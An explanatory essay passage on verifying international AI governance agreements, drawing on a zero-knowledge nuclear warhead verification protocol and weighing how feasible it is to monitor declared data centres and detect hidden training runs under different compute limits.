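Suppose 1,800 neutrons should reach one detector through a genuine warhead. The host preloads that detector with 3,200 counts, so the total is 5,000, and preloads every other detector to reach the same total. An inspector who sees 5,000 everywhere, apart from random variation, learns nothing about the design. If a fake lets 2,600 neutrons through to the first detector, its total is 5,800. The host could prepare one array for the fake by preloading that detector with 2,400 instead, but the total will be 4,200 if the inspector puts that array behind the genuine warhead.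 A fake therefore has a 1 in 2 chance of passing one round and a 1 in 32 chance of passing five. Ann's secret swaps of the two coloured balls work in the same way.

Cosmos' *Fake nuclear warheads exposed with neutron imaging* reports that Philippe and colleagues later demonstrated the comparison on physical objects. Other proposals use an "information barrier", a device that measures the warhead but displays only the verdict. In *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, Glaser, Barak and Goldston object that such devices are difficult to certify and authenticate. Trusted chips have the same weakness. Preloaded detectors avoid it because they produce no secret measurement to hide.

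The protocol authenticates the warheads that the host presents, but it cannot reveal one hidden in a tunnel. Nuclear inspectors, too, need other evidence that the declared total is complete. Their task is easier in some ways, because a warhead has no ordinary civilian use, while businesses use millions of AI chips. A hidden warhead also remains a single object that inspectors may find later. A hidden training run produces a file that, as Shavit points out, its owner can copy undetectably and run on consumer hardware. However, a large training run occupies thousands of chips for months, which gives inspectors time to notice it.

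### Could this work within a few years?

Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, judge rules on data-centre computation to be unverifiable today but verifiable after five years of serious effort. They reach this conclusion even though they assume that developers can spread training across many small sites with little loss of efficiency. One version of their plan needs special-purpose monitoring hardware in data centres and a shared facility that both sides have checked. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) also describes its proposals as feasible, though many are still only ideas. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* cites nuclear arms control as an encouraging precedent.

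Baker and colleagues are more cautious. They found a plausible solution to every problem they identified, but they expect states to be able to get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. Whistleblower programmes and interviews could start sooner, although nobody knows how reliable they would be.

The main reasons to doubt such verification come from people who favour controlling AI hardware. Koopmanschap and Barten expect inspectors to be able to monitor declared chips and track new ones, because only a few companies can make the essential parts, but they expect the search for hidden chips to fail first. As algorithms improve, developers need fewer operations to reach a given capability, so a treaty has to lower its limit on computation and inspectors have to find smaller clusters. Baker and colleagues agree that no fixed limit can hold indefinitely. *There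 is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a draft design for monitoring declared hardware, acknowledges that the design fails if a government can build secret data centres, and calls that problem more political than technical.

The optimists have the better case for declared data centres, where the remaining work is mostly engineering and inspectors can demand access. For hidden ones, the chance of detection depends heavily on the limit on operations. A run of 10^27 operations in one year would take about 80,000 of the chips in the example, enough to give people a reasonable chance of noticing through satellite images, power companies or whistleblowers. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI propose a treaty led by the United States and China, with a limit of 10^24. About 80 chips, which would fit in a shipping container, could reach that in a year. Inspectors would be unlikely to find them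 from their heat or power use, so such a treaty would depend on tracing nearly every chip already sold and on people being willing to report missing ones.
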